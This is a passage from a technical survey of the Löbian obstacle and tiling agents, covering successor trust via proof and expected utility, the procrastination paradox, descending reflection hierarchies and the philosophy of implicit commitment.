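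*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) changes the definition of a good successor. The task is to accept chocolate and ensure that all later programs accept it too. A program is good in the ordinary sense if every chain of successors that starts with it goes on accepting chocolate. By Löb's theorem, a program that accepts exactly the successors it can prove good in this sense cannot prove itself good. Under the new definition, a program is good if it accepts chocolate and every successor it accepts is *provably* good in the new sense. A program that accepts chocolate and accepts exactly the provably good successors trivially satisfies this definition, so it accepts itself.

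The new definition also admits the old program and everything it would have accepted. But the step from "provably good" to "will always accept chocolate" requires the theory to be sound, which the program never proves. The designers have to assume it when they choose the definition. Payor calls the method brittle and gives the example of a program that accepts a successor after proving that a proof of the successor's goodness *exists*. This program should be acceptable too, but the method rejects it, because accepting it would require the theory to infer that the successor is good from the fact that a proof exists.

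### Trust by expected utility

Instead of asking for proof, the agent could perhaps accept a small chance of failure at each handover, as a comment under Payor's post suggests, provided these chances shrink quickly enough. If they are 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent, 0.125 per cent and so on, they add up to 1 per cent, so an infinite line of successors has at least a 99 per cent chance of never failing. Payor replies that this does not explain why the agent should trust the probabilities.

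Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) replace proof with expected utility. Their agents do not need to justify leaving a successor alone. One agent trusts another if it does not prefer to modify the other when given the chance. The question is then whether an agent ever strictly prefers to change how it will act later.

Under some decision theories, an agent would want to rewrite itself. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. But an agent that considers only its present situation will refuse to pay once it sees heads, so before the toss it would want to rewrite itself to pay. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009, avoids this by evaluating actions from the agent's standpoint before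 it observed anything. Demski and colleagues prove results for two versions of UDT.

UDT 1.1 chooses a complete policy, with an action for every observation. Its theorem assumes only that the environment is fair, meaning that utility depends on the agent's outward behaviour and not on whether self-modification produced it. Any policy that includes self-modification then has the same utility as one that behaves identically without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent chooses all its actions in advance, in a single calculation, so no agent has to trust another whose choices it cannot foresee.

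UDT 1.0 chooses an action only for the observation it has actually made, while remaining uncertain about its other choices. This fits the Vingean principle better, but such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a green and a red button twice, with no memory of its first choice, though it knows which choice it is making. It receives $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other self to press red, it will press red too. The main theorem therefore needs five assumptions:

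- **Limited self-modification.** Each self-modifying action fixes the agent's response to exactly one other observation, and that response is not another self-modification.
- **Fairness.** Forcing a later response is worth exactly as much as acting the same way outwardly and giving that response anyway.
- **Faith in maximisation.** If the agent assumes that a later choice will be the best one, without knowing which it is, it expects at least as much utility as from the best specific choice it can consider.
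- **Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later choice that looks best by itself is also the best in combination with its present action.
- **Self-knowledge.** The agent is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it need not know what it will choose.

The proof compares forcing a later response with leaving it open. Fairness implies that forcing the response is worth no more than the best combination of a present action and a later response. Faith in maximisation implies that the agent expects at least that much from leaving the response open, if it assumes that its later choice will be the best in combination with its present action. Coordination and self-knowledge imply that it will make that choice. The agent therefore gains nothing by forcing the response, and does not strictly prefer any self-modifying action.

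Much of the trust comes from the proof's assumptions. Demski and colleagues compare faith in maximisation to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing the move, and admit that this faith almost violates the Vingean principle. The proof also requires the agent's probabilities to describe its own expectations, which again raises problems of self-reference. Fallenstein and Soares report that one probabilistic system, designed by Christiano and others to avoid the Löbian obstacle, can put off pressing a button for ever in almost the same way as proof-based agents.

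The theorem is also narrower than the question about successors. The self-modifications it covers only determine individual responses and do not produce a new agent with better methods of reasoning. It shows that the agent has no incentive to interfere with its later choices, but an agent that acts on proofs needs a positive reason before it builds anything. An agent that is indifferent to self-modification might still modify itself.

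A realistic agent must also be uncertain about mathematics, because it doesn't have time to work out all the consequences of what it believes. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method developed by Scott Garrabrant and others that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences and improves them as it computes. Payor notes that in the long run such a reasoner comes to expect its future probabilities to agree with its present ones. But this holds only in the limit, so over any finite period its probabilities may be badly wrong. The early ones can be almost arbitrary, which is a problem for an updateless agent because it judges every action from its earliest standpoint. Demski and colleagues list further conditions that they conjecture would give such an agent stable trust in itself, but they have not proved this.

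## How much soundness can be passed on for ever

According to Alexander's theorem, a line of agents in which each vouches for the next must end, yet Fallenstein's sequence of theories goes on for ever. The two results are compatible because Alexander's agents trust their successors about claims that go beyond arithmetic, while Fallenstein's trust theirs only about Π1 sentences. Logicians have worked out much of what happens between these two levels of trust. Trust somewhat above the level of Fallenstein's sequence can also continue without end, but no program for generating theories can get past a certain limit.

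### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky described the main difficulty in 2013 with a story about a button. In Fallenstein and Soares's version, an agent wants the button to get pressed and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and if it does nothing, it faces the same choice at the next step, running the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have found an argument that the button will get pressed later still. It concludes that the button will get pressed either way, so it need not press it now. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

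In their formal version, pressing has a utility of 1, waiting has whatever utility the agent's next version achieves, and the default policy is to press. If the agent's theory includes its own soundness schema, the agent proves that waiting is as good as pressing. If the agent reasons in ZFC, this proof fails, so the agent presses by default. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as the way the paradox is solved in ZFC. They warn that a way round the obstacle may bring the paradox back, because the paradox requires only that the agent trust its successor's reasoning enough.

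The ordinal hierarchy avoids this problem. Its agents can leave pressing the button to their successors for a long time, but the agent at stage 0 cannot, so it presses the button itself.

An endless sequence of different theories is not safe if each trusts the next. Let agent n reason in Tₙ, and let Sₙ be the sentence "some agent after agent n presses the button". Agent n leaves the button alone if Tₙ proves Sₙ, and otherwise presses it. Tₙ can then reason as follows:

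1. Agent n + 1 either presses the button or leaves it alone.
2. If it presses, Sₙ is true.
3. If it leaves the button alone, Tₙ₊₁ proves Sₙ₊₁. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, Sₙ₊₁ is true, and so is Sₙ.

So Tₙ proves Sₙ, and agent n does not press the button. This holds for every n, so no agent ever presses it, and each theory has proved a falsehood.

Stuart Armstrong and Fallenstein drew a theorem from this argument. Suppose that a sequence of theories meets these conditions:

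- Each theory contains PA and has axioms that a program can list.
- Each theory proves every instance of uniform reflection for the next.
- A formula of arithmetic defines the sequence.

Then none of the theories is sound. The falsehoods that Herreshoff's theories prove are therefore not a fault that a cleverer construction could remove.

The argument needs the third condition because Sₙ refers to the whole sequence. If the formula is so complex that Tₙ cannot prove which theory comes next, one can give the agents the relevant facts about the sequence as extra axioms. The argument still works, because a theory that trusts Tₙ₊₁ also trusts Tₙ₊₁ together with all true sentences up to any fixed complexity.

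The theorem is false without the third condition. A counterexample comes from the computable orderings mentioned earlier, whose endless descents no program could trace even if it had access to every arithmetical truth. The theories along such a descent are all sound, and each fully trusts the next. But no rule expressible in arithmetic determines which theory comes next, so a designer cannot use the sequence.

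### Consistency and 1-consistency

Long before anybody applied these questions to agents, the logician Haim Gaifman asked whether a computable sequence of consistent theories could descend for ever, with each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently found the answer, which Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state in two parts:

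- There is a computable sequence of sound theories containing PA, each of which proves that the next is consistent.
- There is no such sequence, even of merely consistent theories, for which PA proves the general statement "every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent".

Fallenstein's sequence is an example of the first part. The second part means that designers who check the links in PA can verify any particular link but cannot prove that every link holds. Fallenstein points this out for that sequence, where the general statement depends on the consistency of ZFC. To be sure that every link holds, the designers need a stronger assumption than the agents need for a single handover.

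The next level is 1-consistency, which rules out false Σ1 theorems and, as a result, false Π2 theorems too. Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a computable sequence of 1-consistent theories in which each proves the next 1-consistent. Their construction uses IΣ2, the part of PA that allows induction only for Σ2 formulas. The nth theory consists of elementary arithmetic and the following sentence:

*IΣ2 proves a false Σ1 sentence, by a proof with code number p, and reflection for Π2 sentences can be iterated p − n times over elementary arithmetic.*

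If n is greater than p, the number of iterations counts as 0. For each particular n, the nth theory proves that no number up to n codes such a proof. It therefore proves that p is greater than n, so at least one round of reflection remains, which is enough to prove the next theory sound.

An agent that used one of these theories would falsely believe it was in a finite countdown from p. There is no such p, because IΣ2 is sound. Pakhomov and Walsh show that the false sentence has no false Π2 consequences. It does have a false Σ2 consequence, namely that IΣ2 proves a false Σ1 sentence.

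A construction by Łełyk and Walsh avoids the false belief. It adapts a method that Albert Visser published in 1988, 25 years before Herreshoff discovered conditional trust, which is essentially the same idea. In Łełyk and Walsh's version, each theory asserts nothing about the next beyond its 1-consistency, and a check of Σ1 sentences replaces the test for a contradiction in ZF. If the construction starts from PA, the nth theory receives the axiom "the next theory is 1-consistent" once a program has confirmed every Σ1 sentence that a certain stronger theory proves with a proof coded by a number up to n. The stronger theory asserts all finite rounds of 1-consistency over PA.

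A program can confirm a true Σ1 sentence by searching for a witness. Since the stronger theory is sound, every search succeeds, and every theory in the sequence eventually gets its axiom. The next theory is 1-consistent, so the axiom is true. An endless line of agents can therefore use sound theories and trust one another about all Σ1 and Π2 sentences, which is much more than Fallenstein's agents can do.

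### Why 2-consistency cannot go on for ever

Pakhomov and Walsh also proved that this does not extend to 2-consistency. No computable infinite sequence of theories starts with a 2-consistent theory and has each theory prove that the next is 2-consistent.

The button story already implies this. If the sequence is computable, "agent n leaves the button alone" means that a certain proof exists, which is a Σ1 statement. "Agent n presses" means that no such proof exists, which is Π1. So Sₙ, the statement that some later agent presses, is Σ2. The argument used trust only in line 3 and only for Sₙ₊₁, so it is enough for each theory to prove that the next one is 2-consistent, meaning that it proves no false Σ2 sentence. Each theory then proves the false Σ2 sentence Sₙ, so none is 2-consistent.

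Pakhomov and Walsh's own proof needs no button and extends to stronger kinds of soundness. Let D be the sentence "some program lists an endless sequence of theories containing PA, the first of which is 2-consistent, and each of which proves that the next is 2-consistent". The proof shows that the theory PA + D proves its own consistency. Reasoning in PA + D:

1. Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be a sequence of the kind that D describes. Let C be the sentence "T₁ and all later theories contain PA, and each of them proves that the next is 2-consistent".
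2. C is true. It says that for every n certain proofs exist, so it is a Π2 sentence.
3. T₀ is 2-consistent, so it is consistent with every true Π2 sentence. Hence T₀ + C is consistent.
4. T₀ proves that T₁ is 2-consistent. So T₀ + C proves that the sequence beginning with T₁ is also of the kind that D describes, and therefore proves D.
5. T₀ contains PA, so PA + D is consistent.

By Gödel's second theorem, PA + D is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes D, and because PA proves only truths, no such sequence exists.

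The limit comes from line 3, because a 1-consistent theory is consistent with every true Π1 or Σ2 sentence but may contradict a true Π2 sentence such as C. If PA proves the general statement about the sequence, though, T₀ proves it too, and the argument works even when T₀ is merely consistent. This gives the second part of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay's answer.

### Agents with a time limit

The agents in the precise version of the button story press only if no proof exists. No machine can follow this rule, because when no proof exists it would search for ever without finding that out. Suppose instead that agent n searches for a number of steps that a program can calculate from n, and presses the button if it has found no proof by then.

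A program can now determine whether any given agent presses the button. Sₙ is therefore a Σ1 sentence, and 1-consistency is enough for line 3. Endless sequences exist at this level, and the paradox does not arise in them. Tₙ still proves Sₙ, but because Tₙ is 1-consistent, Sₙ is true and some later agent presses the button.

The paradox fails at the step from "Tₙ proves Sₙ" to "agent n leaves the button alone", because agent n may not find the proof before its time is up. The agents put off pressing the button until one of them cannot justify a further delay in the time it has, and that agent presses it. The agents may have no useful estimate of when this will happen, so a designer who cares about the date has to include it in the goal.

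### Which goals an endless line can share

The levels of soundness correspond to kinds of goal. The examples in the table assume that a program can calculate what happens up to any given time.

| Each theory proves that the next is | Trust covers | Example of a goal | Endless computable sequence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| consistent | Π1 | The reactor never overheats. | Yes |
| 1-consistent | Σ1 and Π2 | The alarm sounds at some time. Every request gets an answer at some time. | Yes |
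| 2-consistent | Σ2 and Π3 | From some time on, the tank stays full. | No |
| sound about all of arithmetic | every arithmetical sentence | Any of these | No |

The second row covers most of what people ask of a machine, including tasks the agents have to finish and services they have to keep providing. The goals in the third row require something to settle permanently at some unspecified time. Another such goal is that the agents eventually stop redesigning themselves.

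Adding a deadline can move a goal to a lower level of the arithmetical hierarchy. "From some time on, the tank stays full" is Σ2, but "the tank stays full from noon tomorrow" is Π1, and an endless line of agents can trust one another about it. However, an agent with the stricter goal will reject a plan that fills the tank permanently at some unknown later date.

The negative answers apply to trust about all sentences of a class. They do not rule out shared trust about one particular Σ2 goal, which may be easy to establish by other means. But an agent usually needs to trust its successors about the whole class if it expects them to meet new situations and to prove things about those situations that it cannot foresee.

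### Sequences that no program can generate

If each agent is a program that receives no outside input, one can simulate the whole line, so the sequence of theories is computable. Agents that learn from their surroundings might follow an uncomputable sequence. Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov independently asked whether 2-consistency could continue for ever along a sequence that a program could compute if given answers to the halting problem or to somewhat harder questions.

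Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on both the sequence's complexity and how it is described. A formula can specify the nth theory either by defining its set of axioms (the slice encoding) or by identifying a program that lists them (the index encoding). For computable sequences the choice makes no difference, because a theory that contains PA can prove the result of the computation that identifies its successor. For other sequences, a theory may be unable to prove which theory comes next.

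With indices, there is a further choice about what each theory has to prove. It may prove the uniform statement "whatever program the formula picks out next, that program's theory is 2-consistent". Or it may prove the 2-consistency of the particular program that comes next, without referring to the formula. For 2-consistency over PA, the results are:

| Description of the sequence | Possible with | Impossible with |
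|---|---|---|
| Axioms (slices) | a Π1 formula | a Σ1 formula |
| Programs, uniform statement | a Π2 formula | a Σ2 formula |
| Programs, particular statement | no positive result | a Σ2 formula |

The impossibility in the last row assumes that each theory at least proves that the formula picks out some next program. The pattern continues for m-consistency with m ≥ 2, where the indices in the first row become m − 1 and those in the other rows become m.

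Any sequence of programs computable from answers to the halting problem has a Σ2 definition, so even those answers would not be enough for the uniform version, or for the particular version under the same assumption. Answers to all Σ2 questions would be enough for the uniform version, because a program could use them to check which index satisfies the Π2 formula.

The positive results offer an agent less than they seem to. In the simplest of Łełyk and Walsh's constructions, the nth theory again receives the axiom "the next theory is m-consistent" if it passes a test, but the test now concerns the truth of Σm sentences. No program can carry out this test for m = 2. Every theory does in fact pass, so each consists of PA and one extra axiom, and a program could print all these axioms in order.

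This does not contradict Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem, because an agent may be unable to prove that the printed axioms are those of the theory it trusts. It trusts "the theory that the formula describes", and it would have to know that the test succeeds to identify this theory with the printed one. An agent that examines its successor's code needs to trust the theory in that code under a description it can recognise.

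All these endless sequences are also artificial. Walsh notes that logicians have obtained every known one through self-reference or similar tricks. Łełyk and Walsh doubt whether anybody could construct one entirely from natural theories.

### Trust beyond arithmetic

Π¹₁ sentences make claims about all sets of numbers, and a theory is Π¹₁-sound if every Π¹₁ sentence it proves is true. Pakhomov and Walsh proved that there is no endless sequence of Π¹₁-sound theories in which each theory proves that the next is Π¹₁-sound, provided that the theories contain ACA₀ and have axioms that a program can list. The result holds however complex the sequence is.

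The proof is nearly the same as the one for 2-consistency, and *Reflection ranks via infinitary derivations* (2021) repeats it in compact form. Here D is the statement that there is a *set* coding a sequence, rather than a program listing one. C, the statement about the rest of the sequence, also begins with "there is a set", and the rest of C is arithmetical, so C is a Σ¹₁ sentence. A Π¹₁-sound theory is consistent with every true Σ¹₁ sentence, so the argument still works. Any endless sequence of theories can be coded as a set, so the result also covers sequences that are too complex to define.

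Walsh (2021), in *An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis*, extends the result to theories whose axioms no program can list, as long as a Σ¹₁ formula defines them. These theories must contain a somewhat stronger base than ACA₀. The proof uses neither Gödel's theorem nor a self-referential sentence. Instead, it compares the theories' proof-theoretic ordinals:

1. If U is one of these theories, its ordinal is computable, by a theorem of Spector's.
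2. One can describe an ordering of exactly this length in such a way that the Π¹₁-soundness of U implies that the ordering is well-founded.
3. If T proves that U is Π¹₁-sound, then T proves that this ordering is well-founded.
4. So T has a larger ordinal than U.

An endless sequence would therefore give an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible. At this level, every act of trust lowers the ordinal, even if the designers never put ordinals into their agents.

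Alexander's theorem belongs to the same level. Being an ordinal notation is a Π¹₁ property, so an agent that trusts its successor about notations trusts it about Π¹₁ claims. An agent in one of the endless arithmetical sequences can prove that its successor is right whenever the successor proves that a reactor never overheats or, in the 1-consistent sequences, that an alarm will sound. But it cannot prove that its successor is right about which orderings are well-founded.

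## What justifies the first theory and each step up

Every line of agents, endless or not, starts from a theory that somebody chose. The first agent cannot prove this theory sound, so the reason for relying on it has to come from the designers. If the agent climbs through a progression before it builds anything, the designers have to answer for the climb as well. A climbing agent takes three things without proof:

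- The theory it starts from is sound.
- Whoever accepts a theory may also accept its reflection principle. We will call this the licence to reflect.
- The ordering along which it climbs is well-founded.

### How each assumption can fail by itself

Suppose the agent starts from PA + ¬Con(PA) and climbs a single step, so that the notation cannot be at fault. The base theory is consistent but unsound. Its reflection principle implies that it is consistent, and hence that PA is consistent, which contradicts the axiom ¬Con(PA). Taking the step that the licence permits therefore turns a consistent theory with one false axiom into a theory that proves everything. Halbach (2026), in *Incompleteness, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, uses this example against philosophers who state the licence too boldly. He adds that the person accepting the theory must be able to check any restriction on the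 licence, so limiting it to sound theories does not help.

A sound base theory does not protect the agent from a bad notation. If the agent starts from PA and follows the index that Turing's construction produces from a false Π1 sentence, it reaches an inconsistent theory even though it has applied the licence correctly.

Cases where only the licence fails are harder to find. If a theory is sound and only about numbers, every instance of its uniform reflection principle is true, so adding the principle does no harm. Halbach's case uses a theory that is also about truth. It adds to PA a predicate "true" that can be applied to any sentence, including those that contain "true". Under the axioms, ¬φ is true exactly when φ is not, "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both parts are, and "for all x, φ(x)" is true exactly when every instance is. The axioms leave open which of the simplest sentences are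 true. The theory proves nothing about numbers that PA does not, and is a natural choice for showing that logical deduction preserves truth.

We can extend this theory by adding the axiom that everything it proves is true, then adding the same axiom for the enlarged theory, and so on. Every finite stage proves only truths about numbers. But the union of these stages is ω-inconsistent: for some property, it proves for each number individually that the number has the property, and also proves that some number lacks it. Adding the axiom once more, at stage ω + 1, produces a contradiction. The base theory proves no falsehoods about numbers and the notation for ω + 1 is standard, so the problem is the rule that permits each step up.

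The licence is harmless in pure arithmetic, but even there it does not follow from the other two assumptions. PA may be sound even if accepting its axioms gives no reason to believe that it is. An agent whose program accepts exactly the theorems of PA never accepts RFN(PA), however good its axioms and notations are.

### Intuition and ingenuity

Turing wrote in 1939 that mathematical reasoning combines intuition and ingenuity. Intuition makes spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning. Ingenuity arranges propositions, and perhaps diagrams, so that nobody could seriously doubt the intuitive steps. Gödel's theorem had ruled out replacing all intuitive judgements with a finite list of rules, as some had hoped to do, so Turing tried to do without ingenuity instead. A machine can search through all possible proofs without ingenuity, while people supply the intuition. He wanted the logic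 to show exactly where a step uses intuition, and to strain intuition as little as possible.

In Turing's division, the agent in the model does the work that requires patience, and its three assumptions belong to intuition. Turing described even the added consistency statements as "seen intuitively to be correct". His division identifies where designers have to exercise judgement, but it doesn't explain why their judgement is likely to be right. The judgements also differ in difficulty. Designers judge the axioms of PA once, but notations get harder to judge as the ordinals grow. The licence to reflect seems to be one judgement that people make repeatedly, so a general argument might support it.

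### What accepting a theory commits one to

Feferman asked in 1991 which statements in a theory's language one ought to accept after accepting its axioms and rules. His answer extends the theory with predicates for truth and falsity. For PA, the central argument is short:

1. Every axiom of PA is true.
2. The rules of inference lead only from truths to truths.
3. By induction on the length of proofs, every theorem of PA is true.

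One can then repeat the argument for the enlarged theory. Halbach notes that an autonomous progression based on truth reaches Γ0, much further than uniform reflection alone.

The argument depends on line 3, which applies induction to a statement about truth. PA with the usual axioms for truth proves nothing new about numbers if induction is allowed only for statements about numbers. Feferman's route to reflection therefore needs both the concept of truth and induction for statements about truth. As Brauer points out in *In Defense of the Implicit Commitment Thesis* (2022), the commitment to reflection is then an explicit consequence of the theory of truth, and one has to ask what justifies that theory.

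Many logicians think that accepting a theory is enough to justify the step up to the next one. According to the implicit commitment thesis, anyone who accepts a mathematical theory is thereby committed to statements that the theory does not prove, such as its consistency or its reflection principle. It does seem odd to believe a theory while declining to believe that it is consistent.

Walter Dean objected in 2015 that some respectable positions in the philosophy of mathematics give a reason to accept a certain theory and no reason to accept anything beyond it. He calls such a theory epistemically stable. Nicolai and Piazza (2019), in *The Implicit Commitment for Arithmetical Theories and Its Semantic Core*, discuss Dean's two examples and add another:

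- William Tait's finitist accepts primitive recursive arithmetic, which deals with functions that a program can compute using loops whose length it fixes in advance. This finitist can accept EA, but EA + RFN(EA) is PA. In PA one can prove that the Ackermann function, which outgrows every primitive recursive function, has a value for every input. A finitist who reflected would therefore have to give up finitism.
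- Daniel Isaacson's "first-orderist" holds that PA contains exactly the arithmetical truths that we can perceive through our grasp of the number sequence. Goodstein's theorem, which RFN(PA) implies, is true on this view but involves hidden concepts of a higher order.
- Edward Nelson doubted that 2^x exists for every number x. He would have to refuse reflection even for pure logic. By a shortcut, even a theory without exponentiation can verify that pure logic proves each separate case of induction. Reflection then yields all of PA, as it does over EA, including the existence of 2^x for every x.

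Dean's premises are that these positions are coherent and that the thesis applies to everyone who accepts a theory. Together, they imply that accepting a theory does not oblige one to reflect on it. But Głowacki and Łełyk (2024), in *Reflecting on believability*, distinguish this obligation from a weaker entitlement to reflect. Designers who want their agent to move to stronger theories need only the entitlement, and a finitist who coherently declines to reflect does not show that others lack it. Dean's objection does show that the entitlement depends on why one accepted the base theory.

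### Attempts to derive the licence

Nicolai and Piazza answer Dean by dividing the commitment into two parts. Everyone who accepts a theory is committed to a "semantic core", which includes the usual axioms for truth and the statement that all the theory's axioms are true, but not induction for statements about truth. Since the core proves nothing new in the theory's own language, even a finitist can accept it. Any further commitment, including to reflection, depends on one's reasons for accepting the theory. This makes the thesis compatible with finitism, but the core lacks the induction on the length of proofs that an agent needs to conclude that its successor's theorems are true.

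A bolder defence derives uniform reflection from two principles that look much weaker. Łełyk and Nicolai, in *A theory of implicit commitment*, published in 2022, start from someone who is justified in believing a theory T:

- Invariance: if a simple procedure, which EA can verify, turns every proof in T′ into a proof in T, then the commitments of T include those of T′.
- Axiomatic reflection: if EA proves that φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all *axioms* of T, then T's commitments include "for all x, φ(x)".

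Neither principle alone adds anything to PA, but together they give all of RFN(T). For any formula φ, let θ(m, n) be the sentence "if m codes a proof of φ(n) in T, then φ(n)".

1. For any particular m and n, T proves θ(m, n). If m does code such a proof, T proves φ(n). If it does not, T can check that it does not.
2. EA can verify that line 1 holds for every m and n.
3. Let T′ consist of EA and all the sentences θ(m, n) as axioms. By invariance, the commitments of T include those of T′.
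4. By axiomatic reflection, T′ carries a commitment to "for all m and n, θ(m, n)". This is uniform reflection for φ, and by line 3 it is a commitment of T too.

According to *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), Gödel noticed the fact in line 1 as early as 1938, though his work was not published until 1995. This fact means that an agent can already trust any particular proof that somebody shows it. Trusting all proofs at once is the difficult part, and the two principles allow the agent to do so.

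Łełyk and Nicolai argue that each principle preserves justified belief, so that anyone justified in believing T is also justified in believing RFN(T). However, the proof first turns theorems of T into axioms of T′ and only then generalises. A first-orderist's insight into the number sequence may support every induction axiom of PA without supporting a list of axioms compiled from PA's theorems. Each θ(m, n) is acceptable because one can check it, but no single check covers them all. A first-orderist could therefore apply axiomatic reflection to the original axioms but refuse to apply it to the list.

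Łełyk and Nicolai allow that somebody may be justified in believing FS, a theory of truth closely related to the union of the finite stages in Halbach's case, because everything it proves about numbers is true. But FS is inconsistent with its own uniform reflection, and they accept that their principles give such theories inconsistent commitments. So either nobody is justified in believing FS, or the two principles together do not always preserve justification.

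Brauer avoids this difficulty by starting from certainty, which he defines as the absence of mathematical grounds for doubt. He offers Robinson arithmetic, a very weak theory of addition and multiplication to which Gödel's theorems already apply, as a theory that is certain in this sense. His main premise is that a reason to doubt a conclusion is also a reason to doubt the premises that imply it. Suppose somebody is certain of the axioms of S but has grounds for doubting "if S proves φ, then φ". Then there is a plausible scenario in which S proves φ and φ is false. In that scenario some axiom of S is also false, which gives grounds for doubting the axioms and contradicts the supposition.

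The argument requires "S proves φ" to have its actual meaning in the scenario. PA + ¬Con(PA) is consistent, so the axioms of PA alone do not rule out scenarios with a "proof" of 0 = 1 that corresponds to no finite string of symbols. Ruling them out also requires trusting one's understanding of "finite proof". Most people do trust it, but this is an extra premise. Brauer's conclusion also covers only local reflection, which lets an agent approve a successor for only one job at a time.

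Brauer, like Łełyk and Nicolai, replies to Dean's finitist that the thesis applies to people who accept a theory under some description of its axioms. Tait says that a finitist cannot grasp the general notion of a primitive recursive function, so the finitist accepts each proof in primitive recursive arithmetic without accepting the theory as a whole. Brauer concedes that the first-orderist's position defeats the fully general thesis and defends a slightly weaker one. Łełyk and Nicolai instead insist that nobody can accept PA without knowing what counts as an axiom of PA, and that their two principles require nothing more.

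### Entitlement and believability

Other philosophers do not look for a justification. Horsten (2021), in *On Reflection*, argues that reflecting on a theory can give someone a warranted belief in its consistency without their having justified it. He compares this to perception, where someone who sees a ball may believe that it is round without first proving that their eyes are reliable. With Martin Fischer and Carlo Nicolai, Horsten applies this idea to uniform reflection. As Łełyk and Nicolai report the account, someone who is justified in believing a theory is entitled to its reflection principle if they have no sufficient reason to think the principle false and any attempt to justify it must rely on presuppositions that are no more secure.

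Łełyk and Nicolai reject the latter condition because they think their own principles are more secure than reflection. For designers, the condition about contrary reasons is the bigger worry, because a false theory can satisfy it for years. Gottlob Frege published his axioms for arithmetic in 1893, and Bertrand Russell found the contradiction in them in 1902. Until then, a careful reader could have felt entitled to believe the axioms consistent. Entitlement may excuse that reader, but an agent reasoning from the axioms could have justified any action. Halbach also does not accept entitlement in place of a soundness proof, and points out that people have made bad mistakes even in formulating systems of pure logic.

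Cezary Cieśliński's 2017 theory of believability uses a predicate "φ is believable". Everything the accepted theory proves is believable, and so is everything that follows from believable premises. If φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all believable, then so is "for all x, φ(x)". Applied to the sentences θ(m, n), these rules make each instance of uniform reflection believable. Głowacki and Łełyk argue that formal results favour this approach over its main rivals, although they think the present version cannot achieve everything Cieśliński wanted from it. An agent would still face the same gap as in Weaver's system of assertible sentences. It would have a proof that "if b, then G" is believable, and its designers would have to decide whether it may act on that.

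Recent work is more sceptical. Heck (2025), in *Truth, Reflection, and Implicit Commitment*, finds a sample of arguments for the thesis inadequate and suggests that soundness proofs explain why reflection principles are true rather than justify them. Halbach suspects that implicit commitment is "a delusion". He thinks people who accept PA quickly assume that its axioms describe a structure, or adopt a theory of truth. They then piece together an informal soundness proof, forget the extra resources they used, and attribute the result to PA. Their confidence fades with less familiar theories, because nobody knows what the extra resources should be. This diagnosis fits the defences above, each of which adds something to accepting the axioms: induction for truth, generalisation over a compiled list, or an understanding of "finite proof".

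### Whether the warrant weakens with repetition

If PA is sound and the notation belongs to Kleene's O, every theory built along the notation by uniform reflection is sound. The risks of successive steps therefore do not add up as they would if each step could fail independently. Designers who are 99.9 per cent sure of PA and 99 per cent sure of the notation should be at least 98.9 per cent sure of all the theories together, whether there are ten of them or infinitely many. Their doubt grows only if they choose a longer notation that they understand less well.

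This reasoning takes place outside the progression. It uses the concept of arithmetical truth and transfinite induction on statements about truth. Designers who accept both can use it, but a finitist cannot, and neither can an agent that knows only the theorems of its present stage.

An agent that justifies each stage from the one before has trouble at limits, because having a reason to accept each finite stage need not give it a reason to accept all of them together. Łełyk and Nicolai (2023), in *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting*, prove that applying their two principles repeatedly yields every stage of uniform reflection below ω². Within each block of ω stages, EA can verify all the steps in a single argument, and axiomatic reflection then extends the commitment past the limit. Moving to the next block requires a further proof from outside. They conjecture that a more careful version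 reaches ω^ω. These are lower bounds, so the principles may yield more. But the construction assumes a well-behaved notation for a large ordinal, which the two principles do not justify even if they justify reflecting.

In Halbach's example, each finite stage is as safe about numbers as the one before, but stage ω + 1 is inconsistent, so the warrant does not weaken gradually. Someone who checked only the arithmetical theorems of the first million stages would find nothing wrong. Halbach calls this the overthinking objection. If accepting a theory commits us to endless reflection, we may have to reject theories that seem perfectly reasonable because of what happens far up the progression. He allows that one might call his example unreasonable, but says this would require an account of what makes a theory unreasonable.

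Giving each truth predicate a level does not remove the problem. Halbach also describes a theory with infinitely many truth predicates, each of which applies only to sentences that contain later ones, so the levels descend forever. The theory proves no falsehoods about numbers, but adding its own uniform reflection principle makes it inconsistent. Designers who want the extra strength of truth predicates should therefore arrange them along a well-founded ordering, which again requires the assumption about notations.

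### Knowing one's truthfulness and knowing one's code

The arguments for allowing each step up assume someone who can recognise the theory they accept from its description. A machine that could recognise a description of everything it knows in this way, and also knew that all of it was true, would contradict itself.

Alexander (2020), in *Self-referential theories*, considers theories whose language has a symbol for what they themselves prove. Write Kφ for "this theory proves φ". The theory states its own truthfulness if it contains "if Kφ, then φ" for each formula φ. It states its own code if it contains "Kφ exactly when program e lists φ" for each φ and one particular e. If it does both and contains some basic arithmetic, it is not true:

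1. Let γ be a sentence equivalent to "e does not list γ".
2. Suppose that e lists γ. Then Kγ holds, by the axioms about the code, and so γ holds, by the axioms about truthfulness. But then e does not list γ.
3. The theory has now proved that e does not list γ, and so it has proved γ.
4. If e is the right program, it lists γ, and basic arithmetic can verify this, so the theory is inconsistent. If e is the wrong program, the theory has a false axiom about itself.

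Reinhardt conjectured, and Timothy Carlson proved, that a truthful machine can know that it is truthful and that *some* program lists everything it knows, provided that it does not know which one. Alexander showed that a truthful machine can instead know exactly which program it is, if it need not know that it is truthful.

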